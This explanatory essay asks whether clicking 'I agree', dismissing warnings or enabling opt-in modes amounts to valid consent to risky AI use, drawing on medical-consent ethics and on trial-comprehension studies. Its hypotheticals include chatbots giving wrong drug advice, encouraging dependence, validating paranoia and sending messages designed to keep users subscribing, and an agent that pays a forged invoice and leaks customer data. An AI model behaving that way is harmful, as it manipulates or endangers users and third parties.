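# Can user consent authorize risky interactions with AI systems?

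## What consent does and what counts as a risky interaction with an AI system

Consent permits someone to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. It allows a surgeon to operate, a guest to enter a house and a boxer to throw a punch. The most detailed thinking about consent comes from medicine and medical research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how informed consent displaced trust in the doctor's judgment in these fields during the twentieth century.

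People who use AI products accept terms of service (the standard contract a provider requires of every user), click past warnings, and opt in to modes that are off by default. These acts resemble consent, and companies sometimes treat them as acceptance of risk. But permission has to be for something, and it is often unclear what a user has allowed the company to do by clicking.

### Consent as release from a duty

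A surgeon who cuts into a patient without her consent commits battery, the legal wrong of touching someone unlawfully. If she consents, the same cut is treatment, though the wound and the pain are no different. Her consent releases the surgeon from the duty not to cut into her body, and so removes her ground for complaining about the cut.

Consent waives only specific rights. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, define valid consent as consent that successfully waives a right, and they illustrate its limits with a blood test. A patient who agrees to one permits her doctor to put a needle in her arm and remove blood, but she does not permit anyone else to do so, or permit the doctor to hug her. The doctor must still use a clean needle and a steady hand, and still has the same duties to the people in the waiting room.

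Cave (2020) explains in *Valid consent to Medical Treatment* that English law separates a doctor's duty to obtain consent from the duty to disclose risks. Treatment without consent is battery. A doctor who obtains consent but says too little about the risks may instead be liable for negligence, which is carelessness that causes harm. Basic information about the procedure is enough to defeat a battery claim. In *Chatterton v Gerson* (1981), an operation left a patient's leg immobile, but she lost her battery claim because she had known in broad terms what the operation was. A person can therefore consent to an act and still have grounds to complain that the other party told her too little beforehand or acted carelessly.

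Valid consent is consent that succeeds morally and so releases the other party from a duty. Legally effective consent is consent that a court or regulator treats as binding, whether or not it is morally valid. English lawyers often use "valid" in the legal sense, and Cave found that guidance for health professionals shifts between the two meanings.

### The five elements

Most writers on informed consent divide it into five elements. Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and make a particular decision. Disclosure is what the party seeking consent tells the person. Understanding is the person's grasp of what was disclosed and how it applies to her. Voluntariness is freedom from coercion, manipulation and other control over the decision. Authorization is the act of giving the other party permission to go ahead.

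Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, suspect that no other topic in the field commands so much agreement, but they think the list makes a poor definition. A physician who undergoes a procedure she has performed a hundred times can give well-informed consent even if nobody discloses anything to her. Disclosure is usually a means to understanding, and it is prominent on the list because of malpractice law, where courts need something they can check. Capacity is always capacity for a particular task at a particular time. A patient may be able to decide about a simple, low-risk procedure but not a complicated, dangerous one, and a person in an acute manic phase may lack a capacity that she has the rest of the year.

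The fifth element combines two acts, deciding in favor of a plan and authorizing it. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Informed Consent* prefers a list of seven elements, which separates the two. The distinction matters for software because a person can deliberately decide to use a product without authorizing its maker to do anything in particular to her.

A user can also count as "informed" after being told very little. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots influence users' views, includes a survey statement that informed users should be free to use chatbots "in any way they like, including romantic relationships". In the neighboring statements, informing a user means reminding her that she is talking to a chatbot and that someone designed it in a particular way. She could know both facts without knowing how a romantic relationship with a chatbot might affect her.

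### Two senses of informed consent

Faden and Beauchamp argue that "informed consent" has two meanings that people constantly confuse. In the first sense, it is an autonomous authorization. A person gives it if she has substantial understanding, is substantially free of control by others, and intentionally authorizes a professional to do something. On their account, she must also understand that by authorizing it she takes on some responsibility for what follows and hands over her own authority to do it. In the second sense, informed consent is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as a properly signed form and perhaps a witness or a day's waiting period. Hospital staff call merely getting the form signed "consenting the patient".

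A person can give autonomous authorization without legally valid consent, and the reverse is also possible. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a nineteen-year-old whose twin sister has only one kidney and urgently needs a transplant. Carol has expected this situation for years, and she agrees to donate a kidney after talking it through with the surgeons and her friends. Her decision is autonomous, but her consent is not legally valid because her state sets the age of consent to surgery at twenty-one. Conversely, under a North Carolina statute, a signed form was valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient did not. A patient who received no information had also legally consented if a reasonable person would have agreed when informed.

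Institutions need rules for consent because nobody can inspect a patient's mind at the moment of signing. Faden and Beauchamp judge one set of rules better than another, other things equal, if it produces more autonomous authorizations, rejects fewer of them on technical grounds, and accepts fewer signatures with no real authorization behind them. Carol's authorization was wrongly rejected, and the North Carolina patient's signature was wrongly accepted. An "I agree" button will seldom exclude anyone who means to agree, but it may accept clicks with no real authorization behind them.

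Applying this account to software extends it beyond its original scope. Faden and Beauchamp restrict "informed consent" to medicine and research because the term's history is in those fields, and they observe that people who write contracts and leases tend to say "express written consent" instead. But they accept that the idea could extend to any substantially autonomous authorization, even hiring someone to repair an appliance. The distinction between authorizing something and satisfying a rule about authorization also applies outside medicine.

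### Acquiescence, knowledge and agreeing to bear the loss

Several things that look like consent may fall short of it, including acquiescence. In Faden and Beauchamp's view, a patient who goes along with a treatment because the doctor ordered it may be submitting, much as a child submits to a school principal's punishment. The child does not give permission merely by not resisting.

Lawyers tend to be less demanding. Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, describes actual consent as willingness to permit the other's conduct, or acquiescence in it. His example is a host who invites a dull acquaintance to dinner out of obligation, hoping the guest will decline. If the guest comes, he is not a trespasser, because reluctance does not cancel consent unless it stems from illegitimate pressure. But Simons prefers to understand consent as a decision to permit something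 rather than a passing attitude of going along with it. On that view, it is debatable whether a person who presses "I agree" to make a box go away has consented, because she is willing to continue but it is less clear that she has decided to permit anything.

A person can know about a risk without consenting to it. Pedestrians know that some drivers look at their phones, but they don't give drivers permission to do so by crossing the street. By contrast, a passenger who urges a driver to speed, an example from Simons's *Reflections on Assumption of Risk*, prefers the dangerous option to the safe one the driver could have provided. *The Assumption of Risk Argument* (Katz, 1990) starts from a similar case, in which a person who buys a losing lottery ticket is sorry but would not think of complaining. Most users of risky products fall between the pedestrian and the lottery player. They know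 in a general way that something could go wrong, but would have taken a safer version if offered one.

Accepting a danger is also different from agreeing to pay for the damage. A skier may accept that a badly kept slope could break her leg and still expect the resort to cover the hospital bill. Several judges and scholars therefore object that a person who takes on a risk of injury has not taken on the separate risk of being left without compensation, so only an agreement to give up the claim can bar her from suing. In *Assumption of Risk, After All*, Dorfman (2014) rejects this objection, arguing that someone who knowingly chooses to face another person's carelessness gives up her right to that person's care. On this view, the carelessness does not wrong her, so she has no grounds to sue, even if she never separately agreed to give up compensation.

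Simons reaches a similar result with a footballer who believes, wrongly, that he can sue over an ordinary tackle unless he has signed a release. He never meant to give up a claim, but he consented to the tackle, and that is enough. (English and Canadian law, Simons notes, apparently do require an intention to give up the claim when a passenger accepts a lift from a drunk driver.)

Dorfman's reply that accepting a risk can take the place of a waiver seems right as far as it goes, but it applies only to people who know what the other party has failed to do. His central case is an Olympic marathon runner who knows that the organizers should have called off a race because of the heat, and who runs anyway. He contrasts her with a novice who trusts the organizers and does not notice the danger. The novice has chosen to run the same race but has not assumed the risk.

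### Consenting to a risk and consenting to the harm

Suppose two friends arm-wrestle and one tears a muscle. Simons says we could describe the injured friend as consenting to both the match and the injury, or as consenting to the match and a risk of injury, in which case the law bars him from recovering damages. Simons thinks the second description is more accurate in most circumstances, with an exception for the masochist who is content to be hurt for certain.

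The second description affects how far a permission reaches. If the friend had consented to the torn muscle itself, how it tore would hardly matter. If he consented to a risk, he consented to one of a certain kind and rough size, the sort that comes with two people pushing against each other's hands. An opponent who knew that the table was about to collapse and kept quiet exposed him to a different risk, which the permission would not cover even if the harm were identical.

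### How interactions with AI systems become risky

A risky interaction is a use of an AI system that carries a real chance of serious harm to the user or to others. The harm can happen in several ways, and what a user can permit depends on how it happens.

Some harm comes from relying on bad advice. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can take a cold remedy with his blood-pressure tablets. The chatbot confidently and wrongly says yes, and he collapses the next day. He took the remedy himself, and nobody else did anything to his body. If the company wronged him, it did so by being careless in how it built or presented the product. His consent could therefore protect the company only if it released the company from a duty to take care, which is more than permission to answer his question.

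Emotional dependence builds up slowly. A widower might talk to a companion chatbot every night, stop seeing his friends, and be devastated when an update changes its personality. Companion chatbots are AI systems that people use for an ongoing personal relationship. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that some services report tens of millions of active users. It lists possible benefits for lonely or depressed people, along with suggested risks of dependence and reported cases of self-harm. People also become attached to general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), which draws on interviews, a survey and Reddit posts, found that these users were deeply emotionally invested and that a company's design decisions and shifting priorities left their relationships precarious.

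Researchers do not know how often this ends in serious harm. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Character.AI settled a first wave of lawsuits alleging that its companion chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides, but a settlement does not establish a cause. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the research, treats the evidence so far as identifying plausible risks and vulnerable patterns of use. Conversations that users choose to publish cannot show how common a problem is, or whether the chatbot caused it. The evidence is enough to justify asking users to consent to the risk, but not enough to tell them how likely harm is.

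A chatbot can also influence what a person believes. For example, someone who half suspects his neighbors of spying on him might mention it each evening to a chatbot that agrees with him, and be certain within a month. The same overview points out that an AI system's apparent concern can influence a person who sees it as a friend. It is unclear whether such influence needs permission at all, since people change one another's minds all day without asking. The philosopher Thomas Douglas argues for a right against mental interference, analogous to the right against bodily interference, in a book summarized in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026). On his account, an act infringes this right if it significantly alters someone's mental states through a process that is insensitive to reasons. Douglas includes some purely psychological techniques, such as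 loot boxes in computer games, which work by conditioning. If there is such a right, a chatbot that gives its user a good argument needs no permission, while one that conditions him to keep coming back may need it even if he isn't harmed.

The last case involves agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, sometimes with the user's own accounts. A shop owner gives an agent access to her email and her bank and tells it to pay the outstanding invoices. It pays a forged one, then sends the forger her customer list in reply to his follow-up message. Of these cases, this is the closest to surgery, because the agent needs her permission to enter the accounts. She gave that permission, and the dispute would be over what it covered. Her customers are third parties, people affected by an interaction that they neither took part in nor agreed to.

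### Ana and the companion chatbot

The case of a user named Ana raises all of these questions. She is an adult, and nobody has reason to doubt her capacity to consent. She downloads a companion chatbot and accepts its terms of service, which state that use is "at your sole risk". Some weeks later, a message warns her that people can become dependent on companion chatbots. She dismisses it and continues the conversation. Later, she discovers a setting that reduces safety interruptions, which are messages that suggest a pause or offer the number of a crisis line. She finds these messages patronizing and turns the setting on.

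Ana clearly meant to start using the product when she accepted the terms. The phrase "at your sole risk" does not describe any danger or anything the company might do. It reads more like an agreement to bear losses than permission to do anything, and it is an open question whether someone can agree to bear losses without being told what they might be.

The warning named a danger but contained no request, so by closing it she showed at most that she had seen it. The company's record of the click would be the same whether she had weighed the risk and accepted it or just wanted the box off her screen.

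Switching on the mode looks most like an authorization. After weeks of talking to the companion, Ana went looking for the setting, which named something the company would do differently, and she wanted that change. Controls like this one may be the main way users can protect their own safety, according to *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, though little is known about how users perceive them. Ana permitted the company to interrupt her less, but it is unclear whether she also accepted the risk of becoming dependent, which the interruptions might have helped her notice.

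## What research participants and patients understand of what they sign

A signature or a click shows that a person agreed, but not how much she understood. Medical researchers have been testing understanding since at least 1969, usually by quizzing people after they have read or signed a consent form. Most of the evidence comes from clinical trials, which test treatments on people. Trial participants usually get a long form, a conversation with staff and some time to decide, and many of them still misunderstand basic facts about the trial. Whether this makes their consent invalid depends on how much a person has to understand, which is disputed.

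### What people in clinical trials understand

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies covering 135 groups of trial participants or parents who had decided for a child. It excluded simulated trials with healthy volunteers, so nearly everyone in its figures had faced a real decision. The confidence interval beside each figure is a range of plausible values for the average.

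| What participants understood | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5% |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3% |
| The study's purpose | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7% |
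| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4% |
| The study was comparing treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5% |
| The benefit to them was uncertain | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2% |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| Randomization | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

Participants were most likely to understand their right to leave and least likely to understand how the experiment worked. Only about half understood randomization (chance decides who gets which treatment) or placebo (a dummy treatment used for comparison). Two-thirds counted as understanding the risks, but little more than half could name one when researchers asked. Critically ill participants were less likely to be able to name one.

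Each figure covers a single item, and fewer people will understand several items at once. For example, an average of 67.0% of people understood the risks and 52.1% understood randomization. The share who understood both would be 19.1% if nobody missed both items, and 52.1% if everyone who understood randomization also understood the risks. If understanding one made a person no likelier to understand the other, the share would be 0.670 × 0.521, or about 35%. The real share is probably somewhat higher, since a person who follows one part of a form is likelier to follow the rest. This is only an illustration, because the two averages come from different studies.

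Tam and colleagues found no significant improvement in participants' understanding of any item over 30 years. They suggest four possible reasons: understanding was already as high as it could get, trials had become more complicated, researchers had not tried hard enough, or there was too little data to show a gain. The first is the least plausible, because later experiments with better forms have raised scores. Their literature search ended in 2013, and a newer meta-analysis from 2024 can't replace their figures because PLOS One retracted it over possible manipulation of the publication process (*Retraction*, 2025).

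### What the quizzes measure

Understanding varies widely around these averages. In *The reality of informed consent*, Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021) reviewed 14 studies that had published their questionnaires. The "patients" in their review were all clinical trial participants, people being recruited for trials, or parents deciding for a child. The share who understood randomization ranged from 10% in a study of Argentine rheumatology patients to 96% in one group of American volunteers for an HIV vaccine trial. Only 7% of participants in a malaria vaccine trial in Mali understood the side effects, while about 90% of those in a trial in Botswana understood the risks.

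Some of this variation reflects real differences in understanding. In the Malian study, 85% of urban participants but only 21% of rural ones understood that taking part was voluntary. But the quizzes also differed. The American and Botswanan researchers used true-or-false questions, half of which a person would get right on average by guessing. Tam and colleagues found that participants who had to answer in their own words were less likely to name a risk or to show that they understood the study's purpose or their right to leave. Closed questions therefore probably make understanding look better than it is.

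Delayed testing has the opposite effect. Some researchers tested participants within minutes of the consent discussion, while others waited as long as five years. The longer they waited, the fewer participants could name a risk. A participant who cannot name a side effect two years after joining a trial may have known it when she signed, which is when consent requires her to understand it.

All but one of the 14 studies tested people from memory, which is a poor measure of understanding because people can forget a risk after weighing it properly, or remember words without understanding them. In interviews reported in *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals* (2023), a patient with incurable cancer correctly recalled that a computer would choose the treatment group at random, but then explained that staff would enter the details of the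 patient's condition and the computer would work out which group was more appropriate. This patient would have answered correctly if asked only who or what makes the selection.

There is also no agreed standard for how much understanding is enough. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier review of work from 1961 to 2006, which found that only 44% of people understood that they could withdraw. Tam and colleagues put the figure at 75.8%. They think theirs is higher partly because they excluded surgery and patients with cognitive deficits, and weighted the studies differently. The claim that "half of participants understand" therefore means little without the question they were asked. The more secure finding is that substantial minorities, and sometimes majorities, miss important facts under nearly every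 method.

### The therapeutic misconception

In the 1980s the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues described a common mistake among research participants, who believed that everything in a study was designed to benefit them personally. They called this the therapeutic misconception. In ordinary treatment, a doctor chooses the drug and adjusts the dose to suit the patient, but in a trial the drug may be assigned at random and the dose fixed by a written plan, because the purpose is to learn something that will help future patients. A participant could know every side effect listed on the form and still not understand this difference.

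In 1999, researchers in Boston looked for the misconception by mailing a questionnaire to 287 adults who had just joined cancer trials at three affiliated institutions, and 207 replied. Almost all knew that they could have refused. Of the 53 who answered a question about random assignment in the largest type of trial, 48 knew that chance would decide their treatment. Yet 70% of respondents did not recognize that the treatment was unproven; 29% believed it had been proven the best for their cancer, and 40% were unsure. And 63% did not recognize that the trial might carry extra risks or discomforts.

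These patients had time to consider the trial. About half had discussed it for an hour or more, and they typically signed six days after the first discussion. Patients understood somewhat more if a nurse had been present or if they had not signed at the first meeting.

The researchers also put the questions to the clinicians who had recruited the patients. Only 46% of the 61 who replied agreed that the main reason for cancer trials is to improve the treatment of future patients, compared with 75% of the patients. Many of the clinicians may have shared the misconception, but the "correct" answer may also have been less obvious than the researchers assumed. Four clinicians left several questions blank and commented that the answer depended on the context. The patients' confusion about whether the treatment was proven is harder to attribute to an unclear question, because 82% of the clinicians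 got that one right.

A participant can also understand that she is in an experiment and still misjudge her chances. Horng and Grady call this therapeutic misestimation, and *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* illustrates it with a professional violinist who badly underestimates the risk that a trial drug will damage the nerves in her fingertips. Horng and Grady consider therapeutic misconception always a moral problem because it is a mistake about the kind of activity the person has joined, whereas the seriousness of a misestimation depends on its size and on how much the outcome matters to the participant.

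### Patients receiving ordinary treatment

Much less is known about what patients outside trials understand. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska expect them to understand no more than trial participants, and probably less, because doctors usually take more care to explain a trial than ordinary treatment. They acknowledge that few researchers have checked this.

The best-known evidence concerns chemotherapy. In *Patients’ Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (2012), Weeks, Catalano and colleagues studied 1,193 American patients whose lung or colorectal cancer had spread. Chemotherapy could extend these patients' lives by weeks or months and relieve some symptoms, but it could not cure them. Yet 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer did not understand that a cure was "not at all likely", according to Dana-Farber Cancer Institute's *Advanced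 cancer patients overoptimistic about chemotherapy's ability to cure, study finds*. Similarly, in a later Spanish study, *Clinicians’ and Advanced Cancer Patients’ Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity* (2023), 74% of patients with advanced cancer had an inaccurate idea of whether treatment could cure them.

This test was strict, because a patient who thought a cure was even slightly possible failed it, as did one who was sure she would recover. A smaller study, *Patients and family caregivers report high treatment expectations during palliative chemotherapy* (2021), let patients choose any number of expectations from a list. At the first round of treatment, 8 of 29 patients under 70 and 1 of 15 older patients expected a cure. Many more expected treatment to prolong life. The American result therefore shows that most patients had not ruled out a cure, not that most expected one. Failing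 to rule out a cure is still a serious misunderstanding for someone deciding whether to spend her last months having chemotherapy.

Better paperwork might not correct the false belief. Weeks and colleagues found no association between it and patients' education, and warned that doctors who correct it may leave their patients less satisfied with them. Unrealistic hopes can come from poor communication, but *Accuracy of curability expectations in patients with gastrointestinal cancers* points out that some patients choose not to believe that their disease is incurable, or use optimism to cope. A wrong answer on a questionnaire could therefore come from a patient whose doctor never told her or from one who was told but could not accept it.

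Surgical patients may know why they are having an operation without knowing much about it. *Knowledge and associated factors of patients toward informed consent* (2025) reports on 298 women who had undergone obstetric or gynecologic surgery at an Ethiopian hospital. Although 94% knew the reason for their surgery beforehand, only about half knew what type of operation it was. About 45% did not know its possible complications, and 70.5% did not know the risks of the anesthetic. Only nine had read the consent form. One hospital cannot represent surgery everywhere, but these results show that a signed form may be very weak evidence that a patient understood what she agreed to.

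### What improves understanding

Nishimura and colleagues reviewed 54 attempts to improve consent, all tested in randomized trials, and found that 20 significantly raised understanding. Improved forms succeeded in 9 of 22 attempts, video and other multimedia in 5 of 16, and longer discussions in 3 of 6. Among 230 cancer patients, an extra telephone conversation with a nurse raised the average score from 66% to 83%.

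To combine results from different quizzes, the reviewers divided the difference between two groups' average scores by the spread of individual scores. On this scale, 0 means no effect, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. Improved forms had an average effect of 1.73 overall, but the effect was 2.23 in simulated studies and 0.57 in real ones, where the confidence interval included zero. It seems easier to teach people about a trial when they are only imagining taking part. For longer discussions, the paper gives two averages, 0.53 and 1.03, both clearly above zero.

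In *A Booklet on Participants’ Rights to Improve Consent for Clinical Research*, Benatar, Mortimer and colleagues (2012) asked 282 inpatients at a New Zealand hospital to read a consent form. They did not mention that a quiz would follow, which made the test closer to real conditions. In the forms then in use at the hospital, 44% of the words concerned participants' rights, and this part was harder to read than the description of the trial. Patients who read a standard form answered 52% of the questions correctly. Those who got the rights information in a simple booklet scored 62%, and nearly all of the reliable gain was on the questions about rights. A third of the patients never completed the quiz, and they tended to be older, so the scores may overstate how well patients understand the forms.

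The most recent experiment, *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of the form alone. The researchers asked 334 American adults from a survey panel to imagine that they were patients considering a stroke-prevention trial. Each person read one of three forms online. The first was a 21-page form from a real trial, which required nearly an eleventh-grade reading level. The second was a 14-page rewrite with shorter sentences, tables of risks and a timeline of clinic visits. The third was three pages long and followed a summary template drafted by the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator. Both new forms were below a sixth-grade reading level. Everyone then answered 14 scored questions from memory.

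| Form | Words | Average score | Named the most common risk | Right about randomization | Felt well informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 pages | 7,080 | 65.7% | 31.1% | 57.3% | 93.2% |
| 14 pages | 3,941 | 79.3% | 68.2% | 73.8% | 96.2% |
| 3 pages | 1,376 | 69.3% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 95.9% |

The 14-page form had a higher average score than either of the others, and the small difference between the longest and shortest forms could easily be chance, so brevity alone was evidently not enough. The two rewritten forms were about equally easy to read, so the longer one probably did better because it contained more of what people needed to know. The comparison with the original form is harder to interpret because the researchers changed the length, wording and layout together. Emanuel and colleagues also report that the 14-page form neither improved nor worsened comprehension among less educated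 and minority participants.

The artificial setting probably raised scores in some ways, because participants knew that the researchers would assess their comprehension and a timer on each page encouraged them to read it. It may also have lowered scores, because nobody's health was at stake and participants could not turn back a page or ask staff what a sentence meant. Emanuel and colleagues accept that a good conversation might have erased the differences between the forms.

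### Feeling informed

Across the three groups, 95.2% of participants felt well informed or very well informed, while the average score was 71.4%. These figures can't be subtracted to find the share of people who were mistaken, because the first is a share of participants and the second is an average score. Among those who read the 21-page form, 93.2% felt well informed but only 31.1% could name the drug's most common risk, so at least 62% felt well informed without being able to name it. How well informed participants felt hardly changed from one form to the next, even when their scores did.

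Real trial participants show the same pattern. In the Argentine study of 105 rheumatology patients, described by Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 51.4% rated their own knowledge of the trial as high, but 14.3% scored high on a test. In the Boston survey, the typical patient rated their understanding at 89 out of 100, but these ratings were only weakly related to how much patients knew.

The review *Enhancing informed consent through multimedia tools in pediatric spinal surgery* recommends testing people's understanding directly instead of asking whether they understood, because some overestimate what they have grasped and others want to appear competent or are reluctant to admit confusion. People who do not realize they have missed something will not ask about it, so inviting questions will not help them either.

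### What carries over to AI products

Nobody in these studies was signing up for a chatbot. The most obvious difference is that AI products usually involve no conversation with staff, whereas the form in a trial is supposed to prepare people for a discussion. Ana had only the text when she accepted her companion chatbot's terms of service, so the online experiment by Emanuel and colleagues is closer to her situation than a real trial would be. But its participants knew that their understanding was being tested, and three-quarters reported reading carefully, while many people accept online terms without reading them at all. Users in Ana's position probably don't understand more than the experiment's participants did, though we can't tell from these studies how much less they understand.

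Other differences favor Ana. Her product has no counterpart to randomization or placebo, the two ideas that trial participants found hardest. She can also learn from using it. A person who asks a chatbot for recipes will soon discover that it makes mistakes, whereas a patient cannot try out an experimental drug before signing. People learn less from experience about harms that build up slowly, and Ana could become dependent on her companion without any one conversation seeming dangerous to her.

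The therapeutic misconception may have a counterpart too. Suppose the company designs some of the companion's messages to keep customers subscribing, but Ana believes every message is for her own good. Like the trial participant, she would be wrong about the purpose of the activity, and a longer list of risks would not correct her mistake. Research on medical consent cannot show how many users believe this.

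Software could provide some of the missing conversation. Nishimura and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which an animated computer character explained a consent form. People with adequate health literacy understood more when the character explained the form than when they read it alone, and the character did about as well as a human. That comparison involved only 18 healthy volunteers in a simulated study, so it is a better reason to try the idea than to rely on it. In another experiment, older volunteers who had to retake a quiz when they got an answer wrong averaged 89%, compared with 69% for the others. Some of that gain may have come from memorizing the answers.

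An AI company could run such a quiz cheaply. Along with the warning that Ana dismissed, the company could have asked her which changes in her own life would suggest that she was becoming dependent. A wrong answer would have shown the company that she had not understood.

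## How much a person must understand for consent to be valid

One argument leads from trial participants' poor quiz results to an alarming conclusion about their consent:

1. Valid consent requires a person to understand everything that the other party must disclose.
2. Many research participants and patients do not understand it.
3. So many of them have not given valid consent.
4. Going ahead without valid consent wrongs them.
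5. So much research and treatment that most people accept is wrongful.

Claims 3 and 5 follow from the others, so anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to dispute 1, 2 or 4.

In *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, Millum and Bromwich (2021) call claim 1 the standard view and find it in the main codes of research ethics. For example, the guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences require researchers to provide 26 items of information and ensure that participants have adequately understood them. Yet hardly anyone acts on the conclusion. Millum and Bromwich observe that if research ethicists really believed it, they would want trials to stop until researchers could test every participant and exclude those who failed. This inaction suggests that something is wrong with the argument, but only weakly, because researchers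 have an interest in continuing their trials.

Two cases help to separate the possible replies. In an example from Millum and Bromwich's earlier paper, Miguel has advanced lung cancer and joins a phase 1 trial, an early test in people, of a vaccine that is very unlikely to help him. His doctor gives him a full consent form and explains the main points. Suppose he trusts her so completely that he ignores the form and takes in nothing about the dangers. When she asks a week later whether he is worried about the risks, he doesn't know there are any. He is sure the injection is safe because she is a doctor.

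Suppose another participant, Lena, reads every word of her form. It says that a lumbar puncture, in which a needle draws fluid from the lower spine, may in rare cases cause a passing headache treatable with over-the-counter medicine. Millum and Bromwich use this wording as an example of a misleading form. Up to a third of people who have the procedure get a spinal headache, which can be much worse than the form implies.

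### Choosing to run a risk

The best argument for the standard view is that a person who does not know about a risk has not chosen to run it. In *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent*, Beauchamp (2017) restates his view that informed consent is an autonomous authorization, which requires understanding. His textbook with James Childress, which Kaye (2020) quotes in *Why ‘understanding’ of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research*, contrasts autonomy with "inadequate understanding that prevents meaningful choice". Miguel chose to have an injection from a doctor he trusts, but he thinks there is no danger, so he did not choose to face one. Lena chose to face a small chance of a mild headache. On the standard view, neither has given valid consent, and it makes no difference that Miguel's doctor was careful and the writer of Lena's form was not.

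In *Reimagining Informed Consent*, the legal scholar Koch (2024) argues that the law should require comprehension as well as disclosure. In another article, Koch (2024) warns that without this requirement, patients may agree to major procedures with little understanding of the risks, and consent becomes "a hollow formality".

This argument supports a weaker claim than claim 1. It is a reason for Miguel to know that the vaccine might harm him, but not for him to understand all 26 items on the international list, since a participant can choose to run a risk without understanding, for example, how the trial is funded. The demanding standard is most plausible as a requirement to understand the serious risks.

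Even that requirement has to allow for people who don't want to know. Research participants are generally free to waive most of the disclosure, and Sreenivasan, in *Waiver or understanding?*, infers from this that they can validly consent without understanding most of its content. A defender of the demanding standard can reply that a person who asks the doctor not to describe the risks knows there are some. Unlike Miguel, she has chosen to face them without hearing the details.

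### Where to set the bar

Whether many participants understand too little depends on how much understanding is required. Millum and Bromwich suggest a charitable reading of the research codes, on which participants need only a rough idea of how likely and how bad the most common and most serious harms are. A participant who cannot explain randomization could still meet this standard. But the lower standard reduces the problem without removing it, because about a third of trial participants do not understand the risks by the measures researchers have used.

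Experts find it hard to hold to their own standards for how much a person must understand. Beskow and Weinfurt (2019) asked a panel to agree on what people must understand before they join a biobank, which stores samples and data for research, and then showed the panel evidence that many American adults would not understand it. According to Millum and Bromwich, a third of potential participants still missed something after reviewing the information and retaking a comprehension test. The panel shifted sharply toward requiring less, and on several items more than 30% of the experts were unwilling to exclude people who did not understand.

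The experts may have relaxed their first standard because they realized it was too strict, or because it was inconvenient. The first explanation is plausible for a biobank, where a participant who misses a fact has little to lose. It would be much less reassuring in Miguel's trial.

### Disclosure without understanding

Gopal Sreenivasan disputed claim 1 in the *Lancet* in 2003. Bromwich (2014) explains in *Understanding, interests and informed consent* that Sreenivasan thinks the standard view merges two duties, to disclose information and to obtain voluntary consent. Researchers disclose information hoping that participants will understand it, but the consent can still be valid if they don't. In *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, Sreenivasan (2007) says the standard view mistakes an ethical aspiration for a minimum standard, and he also objects to making researchers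 solely responsible for participants' understanding. Participants still need to know what it means to consent and roughly what they will undergo.

Sreenivasan argued in 2003 that a patient's consent to join a trial can be "perfectly valid" even if she does not understand the trial, when independent reviewers have found that its likely benefits to the participants themselves outweigh its risks. Sreenivasan reasons that enforcing a comprehension requirement would endanger valuable research, so the requirement needs a strong justification. The obvious justification is that people who understand a trial can protect their own interests. But if reviewers have found that the trial is likely to benefit participants on balance, joining is in the patient's medical interest whether or not she knows it.

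Bromwich objects that hardly any trials fit this description. Even a trial comparing two ordinary treatments usually adds blood draws, scans or biopsies that carry some risk and don't benefit the patient. A few studies of routine practice add no such procedures, but their participants are right to think they are receiving ordinary care, so they have no misconception to excuse. The objection is strong if a patient could get ordinary treatment instead, but weaker if she would otherwise get no treatment, because even a very risky procedure can then be the better option, as Jansen (2022) notes in *Two Models of Informed Consent*. Miguel cannot rely on Sreenivasan's argument in any case, because it excludes phase 1 trials.

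Sreenivasan also proposed treating an ignorant decision to join such a trial the same as an ignorant refusal. Bromwich replies that the two are morally different, because a person who refuses out of ignorance may miss a benefit, but nobody does anything to her body that requires her permission.

Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, give a different reason for separating disclosure from understanding. They imagine a drug with four risks: A, B, C and D. In one version, the researcher knows only about A and B. She discloses both, adds that there may be unknown risks, and the participant agrees. His consent seems valid. In the other version, the researcher also knows about C but does not disclose it. The participant hears the same words and agrees, but his consent seems invalid.

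He understood the same information about the drug each time, so Bromwich and Millum locate the difference in the researcher's conduct. By hiding C, she controls what he can consider and so takes over part of his decision. They call this fraudulent disclosure, even if the researcher doesn't intend to cheat anyone. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients. A doctor told most of them that the injection was a skin test for immunity or resistance. The researchers left out the word "cancer" because they thought it would cause needless fear, but that kind motive did not give them the right to decide for their patients.

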